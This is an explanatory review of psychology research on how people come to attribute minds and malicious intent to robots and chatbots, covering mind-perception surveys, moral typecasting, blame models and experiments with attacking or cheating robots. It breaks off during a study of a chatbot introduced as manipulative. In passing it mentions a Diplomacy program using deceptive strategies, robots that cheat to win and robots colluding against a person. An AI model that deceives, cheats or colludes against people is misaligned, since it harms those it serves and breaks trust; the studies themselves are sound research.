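# How people come to see AI systems as malicious, and what follows from it

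## What it means to see a mind, or malice, in a machine

People attribute thoughts, feelings and motives to many things besides other people, including pets, companies, gods, cars and computers. Psychologists call this mind perception, the judgement that something has mental capacities, whether or not it does. When an AI system such as a robot, chatbot or software agent does damage, people sometimes attribute a motive to it and say it meant to do harm. Most of the relevant psychology began with studies of how people judge human wrongdoers. Researchers later applied it to machines, often using robots that existed only in written scenarios.

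Suppose a chatbot tells a user with kidney disease to take a common painkiller. She follows the advice and her kidneys get worse. One observer calls the chatbot broken, another calls it careless, and a third calls it cruel. They agree that the advice caused the injury but disagree about what, if anything, the chatbot understood or wanted. The first observer explains the injury without attributing a mind to the chatbot. The second thinks it understood enough to have foreseen the injury, and faults it for taking no precaution. The third thinks it knew what the painkiller would do and wanted that to happen.

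There are other states of mind between carelessness and cruelty. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy foresees the patient's nausea but doesn't intend it, because the nausea is not part of the plan. A person can also intend a harm without wanting it. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) cites research on people forced at gunpoint to kill. Observers judged such a killer more immoral if he had wanted the victim dead anyway, although he had no choice in either case.

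Malice is knowing that an act will harm someone and wanting that harm. Carelessness is not malice, and neither is causing harm as a side effect, even a foreseen one. This definition fits psychological findings on ordinary moral judgement. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) summarises work by Fiery Cushman in which people judged behaviour especially wrong when the person acting believed it would turn out badly and wanted it to, whether or not it did.

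### Agency and experience

Someone who calls a chatbot cruel is attributing a good deal of mind to it, and people can attribute some mental capacities to a thing without attributing others. The usual starting point is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a web survey in which 2,040 respondents completed 2,399 questionnaires. Each questionnaire covered a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or a single personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents used a five-point scale to compare thirteen characters in all 78 possible pairs. The characters included a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, several adults, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, and Kismet, a robot built for social interaction.

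The researchers averaged the answers for each of the thirteen characters and looked for capacities whose scores rose and fell together from one character to the next. The eighteen capacities fell into two groups. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, included eleven of them, among them hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and desire. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents saw God as having much agency and little experience, and they rated the robot similarly.

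Agency and experience were linked to different moral attitudes. When asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, respondents tended to pick the one with more agency (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). When asked which one it would be more painful for them to harm, they tended to pick the one with more experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Gray and colleagues connected this with an old philosophical distinction between moral agents, who do good or harm and can be held responsible for it, and moral patients, to whom good or harm is done.

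The link between agency and punishment is a little less impressive than it looks, because "morality" was itself one of the seven agency capacities. Agency, the second dimension, also accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation, compared with 88 per cent for experience. Other researchers have divided the mind differently. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, mention two schemes with three dimensions, one of which uses body, heart and mind. There are also models with one dimension and with five, but work on machines still commonly uses two.

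Malice involves both dimensions. Knowing that the painkiller is dangerous and planning the advice belong to agency, while wanting the user to suffer belongs to experience, which included desire and rage in the 2007 survey. If people think of machines as planners without feelings, they should find it easier to see calculation in a chatbot than cruelty.

### How much mind people grant to actual systems

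The largest direct comparison is *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025). It covered 26 entities, including AI systems, and each of its 975 American participants rated 13 of them after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Two questions measured agency, one about making plans and working towards goals and one about self-control. Two measured experience, one about pain and one about pleasure. Two more measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

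| Average rating | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 21.85 | Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy: 39.42 | Rock: 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 4.86 | Jennie: 16.87 | Plate: 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23.20 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car: 54.58 | Plate: 9.33 | 94.28 |

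Participants rated Cicero's agency about the same as that of a chicken or a human toddler. They rated nearly every system close to the inanimate objects on experience, and gave ChatGPT no more capacity for pain and pleasure than a rock. Ratings of moral agency were higher and varied more. ChatGPT scored about as high as a cat and the Tesla about as high as a chimpanzee, though both scored far below a corporation.

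So people hold some machines responsible to a degree that their view of the machine's mind does not explain. Among the AI systems, ten extra points of agency went with roughly three extra points of moral agency, and ten extra points of experience with nearly as many, but the two together accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation in moral agency. Cicero, whose description mentioned that it can "use deceptive strategies", had the highest agency of any system, yet it scored above only Roomba and AlphaZero, another game-playing program, on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the stakes matter, since a car, unlike a Diplomacy program, can kill someone. The first of their two moral questions fits this explanation, because a respondent could answer it by thinking about how bad a crash would be. The questions also could not fully separate views of the car from views of Tesla, although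 a supplementary analysis suggested that this was unlikely to explain the result. None of the questions covered whether a system could want to hurt anyone.

Participants were rating descriptions of systems, some of them unfamiliar, but more recent figures show the same pattern. Banks and Li recruited people at fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum. Before talking with a chatbot, these people rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on a scale from 1 to 7. Banks and Li warn against treating such ratings as fixed. The same person may see a mind in an AI at one moment and deny it at another, and how people act with a machine can differ from what they report on a questionnaire.

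### Moral typecasting and the moral dyad

These ratings describe machines that are not involved in any harm. Harm may change the ratings, and the theory in *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) predicts how. Gray and Wegner observe that a typical moral event takes two parties, as a theft needs a thief and an owner. They call this pair the moral dyad, and they propose that people apply its either/or structure to individuals, so that the more someone looks like a moral agent, the less that person looks like a moral patient, and the reverse.

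Their experiments asked about two men, Michael and Jeffrey, who were alike in every respect but one. In one version, Jeffrey had been born less sensitive to pain, and the two men had stolen a car together. Asked who was more responsible, on a scale from 1 (definitely Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey), participants gave an average answer of 4.41, slightly on Jeffrey's side. In another version, Jeffrey had taken the lead in bringing in polluting policies at work, and somebody later spilled scalding coffee on both men. Asked who felt more pain, participants gave an average answer of 3.64, slightly on Michael's side. These shifts are reliable but small, and the task gave people little else to go on. The pattern was stronger across fourteen targets that ranged from an orphan to Hitler. The more blame or praise a person deserved, the less pain people expected that person to feel from stepping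 on glass (a correlation of −0.67).

In a further experiment, people thought Jeffrey would feel less pain from a fall if he had talked Michael into leaving a restaurant without paying, but not if he had talked Michael into booking certain flights. They rated his behaviour as no less intentional in the flights case. Typecasting therefore required a moral act, not just competence, which matters for capable machines.

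If the dyad leads people to expect two parties, then seeing one should make them look for the other, which Gray, Young and Waytz call dyadic completion. When suffering has no obvious culprit, people look for one, and not only among human beings. A court in medieval France tried and hanged a pig found next to a dead child. Elsewhere people have blamed witches, spirits or God for illness and failed harvests. Gray and Wegner looked for the same tendency in an experiment with 76 participants, who read about a schoolteacher on a train seized by terrorists. Participants rated the teacher's responsibility for the passengers' successful revolt at 2.46 on a four-point scale when an orphan was beside him, and at 2.07 when a decorated Red Cross pilot was. The difference fits the theory, but participants may also have assumed that an orphan of eleven would contribute less to a revolt than a pilot, leaving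 more for the teacher to have done. The historical cases show only that people sometimes blame strange culprits, not how often they do.

Critics can object that some moral wrongs have no victim, and Gray, Young and Waytz spend several pages on possible examples, such as consensual incest. That dispute matters little here, because when a machine does harm, there is normally a victim.

The theory predicts that when a chatbot's user is harmed, people will look for someone to blame, and may blame the chatbot if they see no human responsible. They should then see more agency in it than in a chatbot that gave harmless advice, and be more willing to say that it acted on purpose. They should also see even less capacity to suffer in it, though those ratings are already only 5 to 17 out of 100 and can't fall much further. People should put less blame on a chatbot that seems able to suffer.

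The last prediction fits poorly with the survey of AI systems, in which perceived experience correlated positively with perceived moral agency. This correlation does not refute typecasting, because it may reflect a general readiness to grant machines any mind at all. The theory is also incomplete, because it predicts that people will look for a moral agent but not whether they will settle on the chatbot, the company behind it or the user who trusted it.

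### The opposite prediction

Research on dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to others, suggests instead that people see less mind in those who do harm. People often describe violent criminals as animals or cold machines, which denies them reason or civility. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, tested this view against typecasting in six studies. In the first, 60 Americans read about a man called John who mugged people at night, worked in retail, or volunteered for charity in the evenings. They then rated him on seven mental abilities from the 2007 mind survey, such as making plans and working towards goals. On a scale from 1 to 7, the mugger scored 3.35, the retail worker 5.06 and the volunteer 5.95.

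That is a large gap in the direction that typecasting rules out. Part of it may come from the wording, because the agency capacities in the mind survey include morality and self-control, and a man who mugs strangers will score low on those almost by definition. In a later study, the researchers added a different set of traits, such as tenacious, active and energetic, and compared a man who tortured stray animals with a guitarist and a charity volunteer. After they adjusted for how much people liked each man, the torturer still scored below the volunteer, but the difference from the guitarist was only marginal. They also tested a fictional cigarette company. Participants attributed more agency to it when its cigarettes were comparatively mild, but their ratings did not differ between the harshest brand and an ordinary one.

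The two camps were partly measuring different things. Gray and Wegner mostly asked about responsibility, blame and whether an act was intentional, while Khamitov and colleagues asked about reasoning, planning and self-control. Someone can think that a mugger fully meant to hurt his victim and also that he has poor self-control. Khamitov and colleagues considered two explanations for the lower ratings. People might infer that anyone who does such a thing must be irrational, or they might want to see the wrongdoer as less capable because that makes him easier to punish. Their last study favoured the first explanation.

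Dehumanisation research predicts that bad advice will make the chatbot look less capable, because a system that hurts the people it should help has poor judgement. This is close to the view of the observer who called it broken, while typecasting leads towards the view of the observer who called it cruel. The dehumanisation prediction does not apply directly to a chatbot, because a chatbot has no full humanity to lose and neither set of experiments used one. Later experiments with violent and cheating robots tested both predictions.

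### From harm to blame

The Path Model of Blame, which Malle and colleagues developed, describes the order in which people work out whom to blame and how much. The process begins when someone notices that an event has violated a norm, as when a patient gets worse after following advice. The observer then judges whether an agent caused the event. If none did, the observer may be sad or angry but has no one to blame. If one did, the observer judges whether that agent caused it intentionally, and what the observer considers next depends on the answer.

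If the observer judges that the agent acted intentionally, they consider its reasons. Good reasons, such as self-defence, reduce blame to a minimum, and selfish or vengeful ones increase it. If the observer judges that the agent acted unintentionally, as in ordinary negligence, they instead consider whether it had an obligation to prevent the event and whether it had the capacity to do so. Capacity includes being able to foresee the event as well as being able to stop it.

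The three observers of the chatbot reached their judgments at different points on the path. The one who said "cruel" decided that the chatbot acted intentionally, and for a reason that makes things worse. The one who said "careless" decided that it acted unintentionally but should have warned the user and could have. The one who said "broken" never accepted the chatbot as the kind of agent that can be blamed. According to Malle and colleagues, such an agent must be able to understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people blame infants little or not at all. People may still blame someone else. When a dog bites a child in a park, they note, people quickly look for the owner, who had a duty to prevent it. A person who regards the chatbot as a faulty product can look in the same way for its deployer, the company that offers it to users.

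Most of the evidence for this order comes from the researchers' own laboratory and concerns human culprits. In some experiments, participants read about a bad event and could ask any question before assigning blame. They asked first about causes, then, once they knew a person had caused the event, about intention, and then about reasons. Their priorities were the same when the researchers instead offered them pieces of information, even with only two seconds to accept or refuse. People also took longer to revise their blame when new information implied that an apparent accident was intentional. Most people who read that Eric broke Monica's arm assume it was an accident, and they revised their blame more slowly when they then learned of a reason Eric had for doing it than when they learned whether he could have avoided it.

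Observers do not always go through every step of the Path Model. Someone who already thinks that a rival group always means harm has decided that an act was intentional before seeing any evidence, and Malle and colleagues count such preset answers among the model's shortcuts. A firm belief that AI systems are hostile could work in the same way. The Path Model still predicts that blame for a machine will change with information about what the machine knew and intended, whereas dyadic completion predicts that a worse injury will by itself make the harm look more intended. Malle and colleagues point out that early findings of heavier blame for worse outcomes proved hard to replicate, though they do not deny that outcomes matter.

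They also deliberately leave the word "responsibility" out of the model. Researchers have used it to mean causing an event, having a duty, acting intentionally and deserving blame. A participant who rates a self-driving car as "morally responsible" may mean any of these.

### The intentional stance

Someone who says that a chatbot wanted to hurt a user may not believe that it has wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His standard example is a chess computer. An opponent who knows nothing about its program can still foresee many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Coyne's *Intentional systems* (2023) quotes Dennett's caveat that he is not claiming such a system really has beliefs and desires. The assumption only has to yield good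 predictions. Theriault and Young (2014) add that people can say a car has a mind of its own while knowing that it has none.

It follows that talk of goals is not in itself a mistake, and that we can't tell from a sentence such as "it wanted her to get hurt" whether the speaker means it literally. Experiments on a farming robot that risks poisoning people examine that question. A single bad answer about a painkiller is compatible with all three descriptions of the chatbot, but the stance offers a way to compare them without settling whether the chatbot has a mind. If it is broken, its errors should be unrelated to whom they hurt, and some will be harmless. If it is careless, its errors should cluster where a safe answer needed a check that it skipped, such as asking about other illnesses. If it is cruel, it should give worse advice to people it can hurt more, and it should find another way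 to cause the injury when someone blocks the first.

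## Robots that attack and robots that cheat

Typecasting predicts that people will see more agency in a robot after it hurts someone, while research on dehumanisation predicts that they will see less. Most of the evidence for both predictions came from studies of human wrongdoers until Swiderska and Küster (2020) tested reactions to a robot in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*. In their three experiments, a care robot attacked an elderly man, and on balance people saw less mind in it. In other experiments, people played games against a robot that cheated, and they saw more mind in it. The two groups of studies differ in several ways at once, so the effect of the harm itself is not easy to isolate.

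### A care robot that attacks

In the first experiment, 125 participants read a short text about social robots and their possible use as carers, then a story in which an old man trips while walking and a care robot either attacks him or fails to support him. Participants then rated the robot from 1 to 7 on sixteen mental capacities. Seven concerned experience, such as desire, pleasure and fear. Another seven concerned agency, such as planning actions, remembering events, understanding others and knowing right from wrong. The last two were consciousness of oneself and of the surrounding world.

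Participants rated the robot that attacked lower on agency than the robot that failed to help, a medium effect (d ≈ 0.47, converted from the reported test statistic). They also rated the attacking robot somewhat lower on consciousness (d ≈ 0.40), but their ratings of experience did not differ reliably between the two robots.

Participants also rated how intentional the robot's behaviour was, from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), and their answers make the result hard to interpret. The attack averaged 2.86, only slightly more than the failure to help, at 2.40. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), the attack averaged 2.42 and the failure 4.38. On the whole, participants thought the attack was wrong but did not think the robot had meant it. The observer in the painkiller example who called the chatbot broken took a similar view, and people would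 naturally rate a broken robot low on planning and controlling its actions. Typecasting is a theory about moral agents, and many participants may not have seen the robot as one.

Swiderska and Küster also varied whether the texts described only what the robot did or its internal states as well. Mentioning internal states did not reliably change how much mind the readers saw in the robot, or how intentional they thought its behaviour was.

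In the second experiment, the researchers showed each of 112 participants one of three computer-generated pictures of a human-like robot and an old man about to fall.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Robot attacks with a club | Robot stretches out its arms to him | Robot does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 5.89 | 4.71 | 4.92 |
| Morally right | 2.08 | 5.21 | 3.59 |
| Experience | 2.67 | 3.39 | 2.42 |
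| Activity | 4.87 | 4.13 | 4.05 |

People who saw a picture of the attack had little doubt that it was deliberate. This may be because a robot shown swinging a club looks as if it has a target, while someone who only reads that a robot attacked a person can still imagine a malfunction.

The ratings of mind fit neither theory well. Ratings of agency and consciousness did not differ reliably between the three robots. Ratings of experience did, but only because the helpful robot scored high; the attacker scored slightly higher than the robot that did nothing. Swiderska and Küster suggest that the helpful robot's face may have looked frightened, which would have made it seem more capable of feeling. They still conclude that malevolent robots seemed to have less mind than benevolent and neutral ones, but this experiment does not support the comparison with a neutral robot.

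The second measure of agency that Khamitov and colleagues had used is an activity scale, with traits such as energetic and wilful. By this measure, the attacker had the most agency of the three. Swiderska and Küster attribute this to the club, and they argue that the traits describe what a viewer can see rather than what the viewer infers about the robot's mind. Their objection is reasonable for "energetic" but weaker for "wilful".

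The third experiment used no weapons. Each of 129 participants watched one of four short animations, in which a robot or a human either kicked an old man in the back, so that he fell, or ran towards him as he began to fall and knelt next to him. Viewers rated the kick as far more intentional than the attempt to help (6.30 against 4.52), and the robot's kick as no less intentional than the human's. Yet they attributed less mind to the attacker than to the helper. The difference was large for agency (about d = 0.88, again by conversion), almost as large for consciousness (0.76) and medium for experience (0.48). It was about the same for robots and humans.

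People were confident that the robot had kicked the man on purpose, yet they thought it less capable of planning, remembering and understanding than a robot that helped him. Swiderska and Küster remark that intentionality seemed separate from agency here, although other researchers count it as an aspect of agency. The agency scale may explain part of this. Two of its items were understanding others and understanding right from wrong, and someone who has just watched a robot kick an old man has good reason to rate it low on both. Khamitov and colleagues' study of muggers had the same weakness. Swiderska and Küster report only the average of the seven items, so low ratings on those two could account for much of the gap.

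The third experiment also had no neutral robot. Running to catch a falling man takes foresight and some understanding of his situation, so the rescue may have raised the ratings as much as the kick lowered them. The first experiment is the only one in which an attacker scored below a robot that did not help, and most people in it did not think the attack was intentional.

Swiderska and Küster also asked viewers how much the old man was likely to suffer. The average rating was higher when he appeared with a human (6.09) than with a robot (5.68). They take this to mean that the same injury seems worse when a person inflicts it, and suggest that harm from a lesser mind carries less moral weight. But both averages combine the kick with the rescue, so they are weak evidence about injury in particular, and the analysis was exploratory.

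### When the robot is the victim

Typecasting also predicts that the victim, the other half of the moral dyad, will seem more able to feel. *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) tested this on victims with little or no mind. In four experiments, people attributed more mind to a vegetative patient, a robot or a corpse when someone had harmed it on purpose. In one story, a nurse deliberately unplugs a patient's food supply, and in the comparison story she does her job, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*. Ward's explanation is that people sense a wrong and conclude that someone must have been wronged.

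The Association for Psychological Science reports that people thought these victims more capable of self-control and planning for the future, as well as of feeling pain. Self-control and planning are part of agency, and on a strict reading of typecasting, a moral patient should seem to have less agency. In a fifth experiment, however, people attributed less mind to a fully conscious woman when someone victimised her.

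Küster and Swiderska (2020) put a robot in this role in a companion study, *Seeing the mind of robots*. The 253 participants each saw one picture of a human or robotic face. A hand held out a taser or a flower towards the face, and in half of the pictures the face already had a burn on one side. Participants rated the face on the experience and consciousness items from the attack experiments.

Participants saw more mind in the burned faces than in the unburned ones, and it made no reliable difference whether the hand held a taser or a flower. The robot's average rating rose only slightly, from 2.00 to 2.28 with the taser and from 2.26 to 2.42 with the flower. The human face with the flower had by far the largest increase, from 4.05 to 5.37, but the study was too small to establish that the effect differed between kinds of face. Participants also thought it less wrong to point a taser at the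 robot (3.63, where 1 is definitely wrong) than at the human (2.29).

These results are consistent with the attack experiments because the robot's role is different. The companion study found that an injured robot seems slightly more able to feel, as typecasting predicts for a victim. The attack experiments found that a robot that injures someone does not seem to have more agency, although typecasting predicts that it should. The two could not have conflicted over agency, because Küster and Swiderska left it out of the companion study, considering it a property of moral agents. The moral dyad also probably did not produce the increase in the robot's perceived ability to feel. A burn is a sign of pain whoever caused it, and it raised the ratings next to a flower as well as next to a taser.

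Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot experiment from *The Harm-Made Mind* with much larger samples of 429 and 677 people. Participants read about George, a complex social robot. In one version, Dr Richardson regularly re-oils George's circuits, and in the other, he stabs a scalpel into its sensors. Wieringa and colleagues suspected that the original effect arose partly because George was described as able to detect and show emotions, so they added a version in which George had no emotional abilities.

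Stabbing made George seem slightly more able to feel pain. In the second experiment, the rating rose from 2.14 to 2.73 for the emotional robot and from 1.34 to 1.57 for the unemotional one. These ratings are all below the scale's midpoint of 4, so people still mostly denied that George could feel pain. Describing George as emotional raised the ratings more than the stabbing did, but it did not reliably strengthen the effect of the stabbing.

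The harm had no detectable effect on ratings of George's mind as a whole. Wieringa and colleagues divide this null result into two opposing effects. Harm raised perceived pain, and people who saw more pain also saw more mind, an indirect effect of 0.13 points in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. With perceived pain held constant, harm lowered perceived mind by 0.18 and 0.21 points. The two effects almost cancel, leaving total effects of −0.05 and −0.01. The researchers suggest that readers may first react to George as a victim and then talk themselves out of it, perhaps to make the cruelty seem acceptable. That is possible, but the negative effect follows arithmetically if pain ratings rise and mind ratings don't change. Participants may simply have felt that the story was relevant only to pain.

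Harming a robot can make it seem to have more of a mind, and so can helping it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa found the second effect when they had participants imagine helping a robot (*We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, 2017).

### Robots that cheat

None of the people in these experiments had met the robot or lost anything to it. Participants in the cheating studies were in a room with one. In 2010 Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati published *No fair!!*, in which people at Yale played rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot modelled on an infant. One of the team operated the robot by remote control. Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe three versions of the game, each twenty rounds long. In one, the robot played fairly throughout. In another, it claimed to have won three rounds that it had lost or tied. In the third, it made the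 same false claim in three rounds and also changed its hand to the winning shape.

People took the false announcement for a malfunction, but they saw the change of hand as cheating. They also became more involved in the game with the robot that changed its hand, and attributed more agency to it. In both versions the robot claimed a win it had not earned, but people may have reacted differently because a faulty camera could explain a wrong announcement, but not a switch from rock to paper just after the opponent had shown rock. According to *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), the 2010 team concluded that people saw a mind behind the cheating because it implied a desire to win.

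Litoiu and colleagues (2015) tested that idea by varying whom the cheating helped. Their robot changed its hand after the shapes were out. Depending on the participant, it did so to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie. People were more likely to regard the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version, both during the game and afterwards. This is the most informative comparison in this group of studies because a robot that cheats to lose makes the same kind of movement at the same point in the game, breaks the same rule and behaves just as unexpectedly, so none of these can explain the difference.

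Litoiu and colleagues concluded that people have a "cheating detector", an evolved sensitivity to anyone who exploits them. Yasuda and colleagues point out two other explanations. People may look for an agent behind any bad outcome, and a robot that cheats to win makes its opponent lose. Or they may react to cheating as they would to any broken social norm. Following a norm, such as putting litter in a bin, needs little explanation because it is what people generally do, but dropping litter on the pavement makes others wonder what the person was thinking.

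They tested the norm explanation with eighty people, who each played thirty rounds against a small humanoid robot called NAO. The robot behaved normally for the first ten rounds. After its next two losses, depending on the group, it changed its hand to win, swore, told the participant "you still suck at this game", or paused to stretch its fingers.

The robot's cheating, swearing and insults all provoked strong emotional reactions, while its stretching provoked very little. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise. Participants also talked more when the robot cheated. On average, they spoke 35 per cent of all their words in the two cheating rounds, compared with 15 per cent for insults, 10 per cent for swearing and 7 per cent for stretching, though these shares varied very widely between participants.

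After the game, participants described the robot in their own words, and two coders judged the answers without knowing which version each person had played. Players whom the robot had cheated described it as an agent more often than players who had watched it stretch, and they more often mentioned its beliefs, intentions or desires. One of them complained of the robot's "callousness" and "smug attitude". Such descriptions were not reliably more common after swearing and insults than after stretching, or reliably less common than after cheating. With twenty people in each group, the study therefore cannot show that cheating prompts them more than swearing and insults do.

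The written answers are also hard to interpret. The coders counted a remark that the robot "rigged the game in his own favor" as an attribution of beliefs, intentions or desires. The remark does attribute an intention, but it is also the easiest way to say what happened. A player who watched a robot stretch its hand has no comparable event to report, so some of the difference may come from what people had to describe and not from how much mind they saw. Counting the words people say to a robot has a similar problem, since people also shout at printers without thinking that printers have minds.

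Players can be quick to accuse a robot even when a mistake would explain what it did. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot, Robovie, told forty college students the wrong number of items they had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65 per cent said it was at least somewhat morally accountable, though less so than a human and more so than a vending machine.

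### Looking for an agent behind a bad outcome

Research outside robotics supports the idea that losing makes people look for an agent. Morewedge (2009), in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Participants judged whether the proposer was a person or a computer. They more often said a person when the offers were unusually bad than when they were unusually good.

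Expecting other people to be greedy doesn't seem to fully explain this result, because it was the same when the human players had no money at stake and so nothing to gain from a mean offer. In further experiments, Morewedge had participants gamble while another, impartial participant might be influencing the outcomes. The gamblers were most likely to think that this person had intervened when they lost. In *When Bad Things Happen*, from Carnegie Mellon University, Morewedge compares this with people who lose an important file and decide that their computer is out to get them, but rarely see outside influence when a file is easy to find.

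The tendency may begin in infancy. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, found that six-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as an agent when it caused a bad outcome, but not when it caused a good one.

People also anthropomorphise things more when those things behave unpredictably, as Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues found in *Making sense by making sentient* (2010). In *Making meaning by seeing human*, Waytz attributes this to effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Treating something as if it had a mind gives a person a way to guess what it will do next. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a car. Drivers think nothing of it when the car starts, but when it won't, they get angry at it and treat it as if it had a mind.

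Bad outcomes are often surprising, so the effects of badness and surprise are easy to confuse. The cheating studies help to separate them, because surprise alone did not explain how often people saw the robot as an agent. A robot that cheated to lose or stopped mid-game to stretch its fingers also behaved unexpectedly, but people saw it as an agent less often than one that cheated to win.

Morewedge's first result also complicates the idea that people see malice in machines. His participants decided that they were not dealing with a computer, rather than that the computer had turned nasty. If a chatbot gives harmful advice, the same tendency could lead a user to suspect a person behind it, such as a hacker or someone at the company, instead of attributing a motive to the chatbot.

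### Why the attack and cheating studies disagree

People only read about or watched the attacks, but they were the victims of the cheating, and being a victim might well matter. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) proposed that people focus on something's agency when they want to predict it and on its experience when they want to be close to it. A player has to guess the robot's next move, unlike someone watching an animation.

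But people also rate a cheating robot as slightly more intelligent when they only watch. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed 179 people videos of either a robot or a man playing the board game Battleship. Each participant saw the same player in an honest game and in one where the player cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. When the man cheated, viewers thought him a little less intelligent (4.48, against 4.68 when he was honest). When the robot cheated, they thought it a little more intelligent (5.22, against 4.95). The differences are small, but they go in the opposite direction from the attack experiments. None of the viewers had lost a game to the robot, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on taking part, though taking part may strengthen it.

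The two groups of studies also differ in what the researchers asked. Their results largely agree on the narrow question of whether the robot acted on purpose.

| How intentional, 1 to 7 | Harmful or dishonest act | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Swiderska and Küster, text | 2.86 | 2.40 (fails to help) |
| Swiderska and Küster, images | 5.89 | 4.92 (does not respond) |
| Swiderska and Küster, animation, robots and humans together | 6.30 | 4.52 (tries to help) |
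| Ullman and colleagues, robot in the video | 5.29 | 4.91 (plays honestly) |

The harmful act has the higher rating every time, though the first difference could easily be chance and the last is small. The findings differ on broader abilities. Swiderska and Küster asked about understanding others and telling right from wrong, which a violent robot seems to lack. In the rock-paper-scissors studies, researchers looked for signs that people saw the robot as an agent with intentions and desires, which a robot can show by cheating. As with the mugger, a person could consistently hold both views of the same machine.

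The two sets of studies also used different comparisons. The cheating studies compared cheating with fair play or a harmless pause. Two of the three attack experiments compared the attacker with a robot that tried to help, and helping can itself suggest a mind. The pictured robot that did nothing is the closest match to a robot that plays fair, and the attacker seemed more active, more deliberate and no less able to feel than it did. The drop in agency in the text experiment is therefore the only clear sign that violence itself makes a robot seem to have less mind.

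Both groups of studies are limited by their age and sample sizes. All of the robots followed a script or a hidden operator, and most of the experiments date from 2020 or earlier, when few participants would have used a machine that could hold a conversation. Wieringa and colleagues ran a close replication with a large sample, but it concerns robots as victims. The attack experiments, with between 112 and 129 people each, appear to have had no comparable replication by late 2026. Some newer work studies more elaborate wrongdoing. *Scammed by robots* (2025) deals with two robots that collaborate against a person. It explains that the person, being left out, is likely to read the collaboration as collusion and come to see the robots as a rival group with a shared goal.

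The attacks also lacked a shared goal, or any goal at all. Swiderska and Küster's stories don't explain why a care robot would want to hurt the man, so a fault in the machine is the easiest explanation. A robot that changes rock to paper has an obvious reason, which is to win. The same distinction accounts for differences within the cheating studies. People saw a malfunction when the robot merely claimed to have won, and they were less inclined to see an agent when it cheated to lose. Perhaps a harmful act makes a robot seem to have more of a mind when the act clearly serves some purpose of the robot's own, and less when it serves none.

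On that account, people should find it easier to see a machine as selfish than as malicious. They could think the robot cheated because it wanted to win without thinking it wanted its opponents to lose. Neither group of researchers asked people whether they thought the robot wanted to harm anyone. A simple experiment could test the account by giving the care robot an apparent motive. People should rate its agency higher if it kicks the old man just as he reaches for its off switch than if it kicks him for no apparent reason.

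## Chatbots introduced as manipulative and chatbots that threaten users

People who played rock-paper-scissors against a robot had to guess its motive from a change in its hand gesture. A chatbot can generate text about its motives and address the user by name. Before they use a chatbot, people also get ideas about its motives from the company that offers it, the news or films. One experiment varied these ideas while keeping the chatbot the same.

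### One chatbot, three introductions

In 2023, researchers at MIT and Arizona State University asked 310 people to try an AI companion for mental health and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Each person first read one of three descriptions, assigned at random. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, the first described the chatbot as an ordinary text-completion program without motives, the second as empathetic, and the third as manipulative, acting nice only to sell a service. All three groups then talked with the same software for up to half an hour.

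In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 160 participants talk with a chatbot built on GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early large language models. The other 150 talked with a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Afterwards, all of them chose the motive they thought the chatbot had: no motive, a caring one, a manipulative or malicious one, or something else.

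Most people accepted the two friendlier descriptions. Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 per cent of those told the chatbot cared believed it, as did 79 per cent of those told it had no motives. Zewe reports that 44 per cent believed the warning that it was manipulative, but Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24 per cent. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the averages in the paper's supplementary file fit a total of only 16 GPT-3 users and 17 ELIZA users who chose "manipulative", whichever description they had read. About 100 people received the warning, so even if all 33 were among them, they would be only a third of that group.

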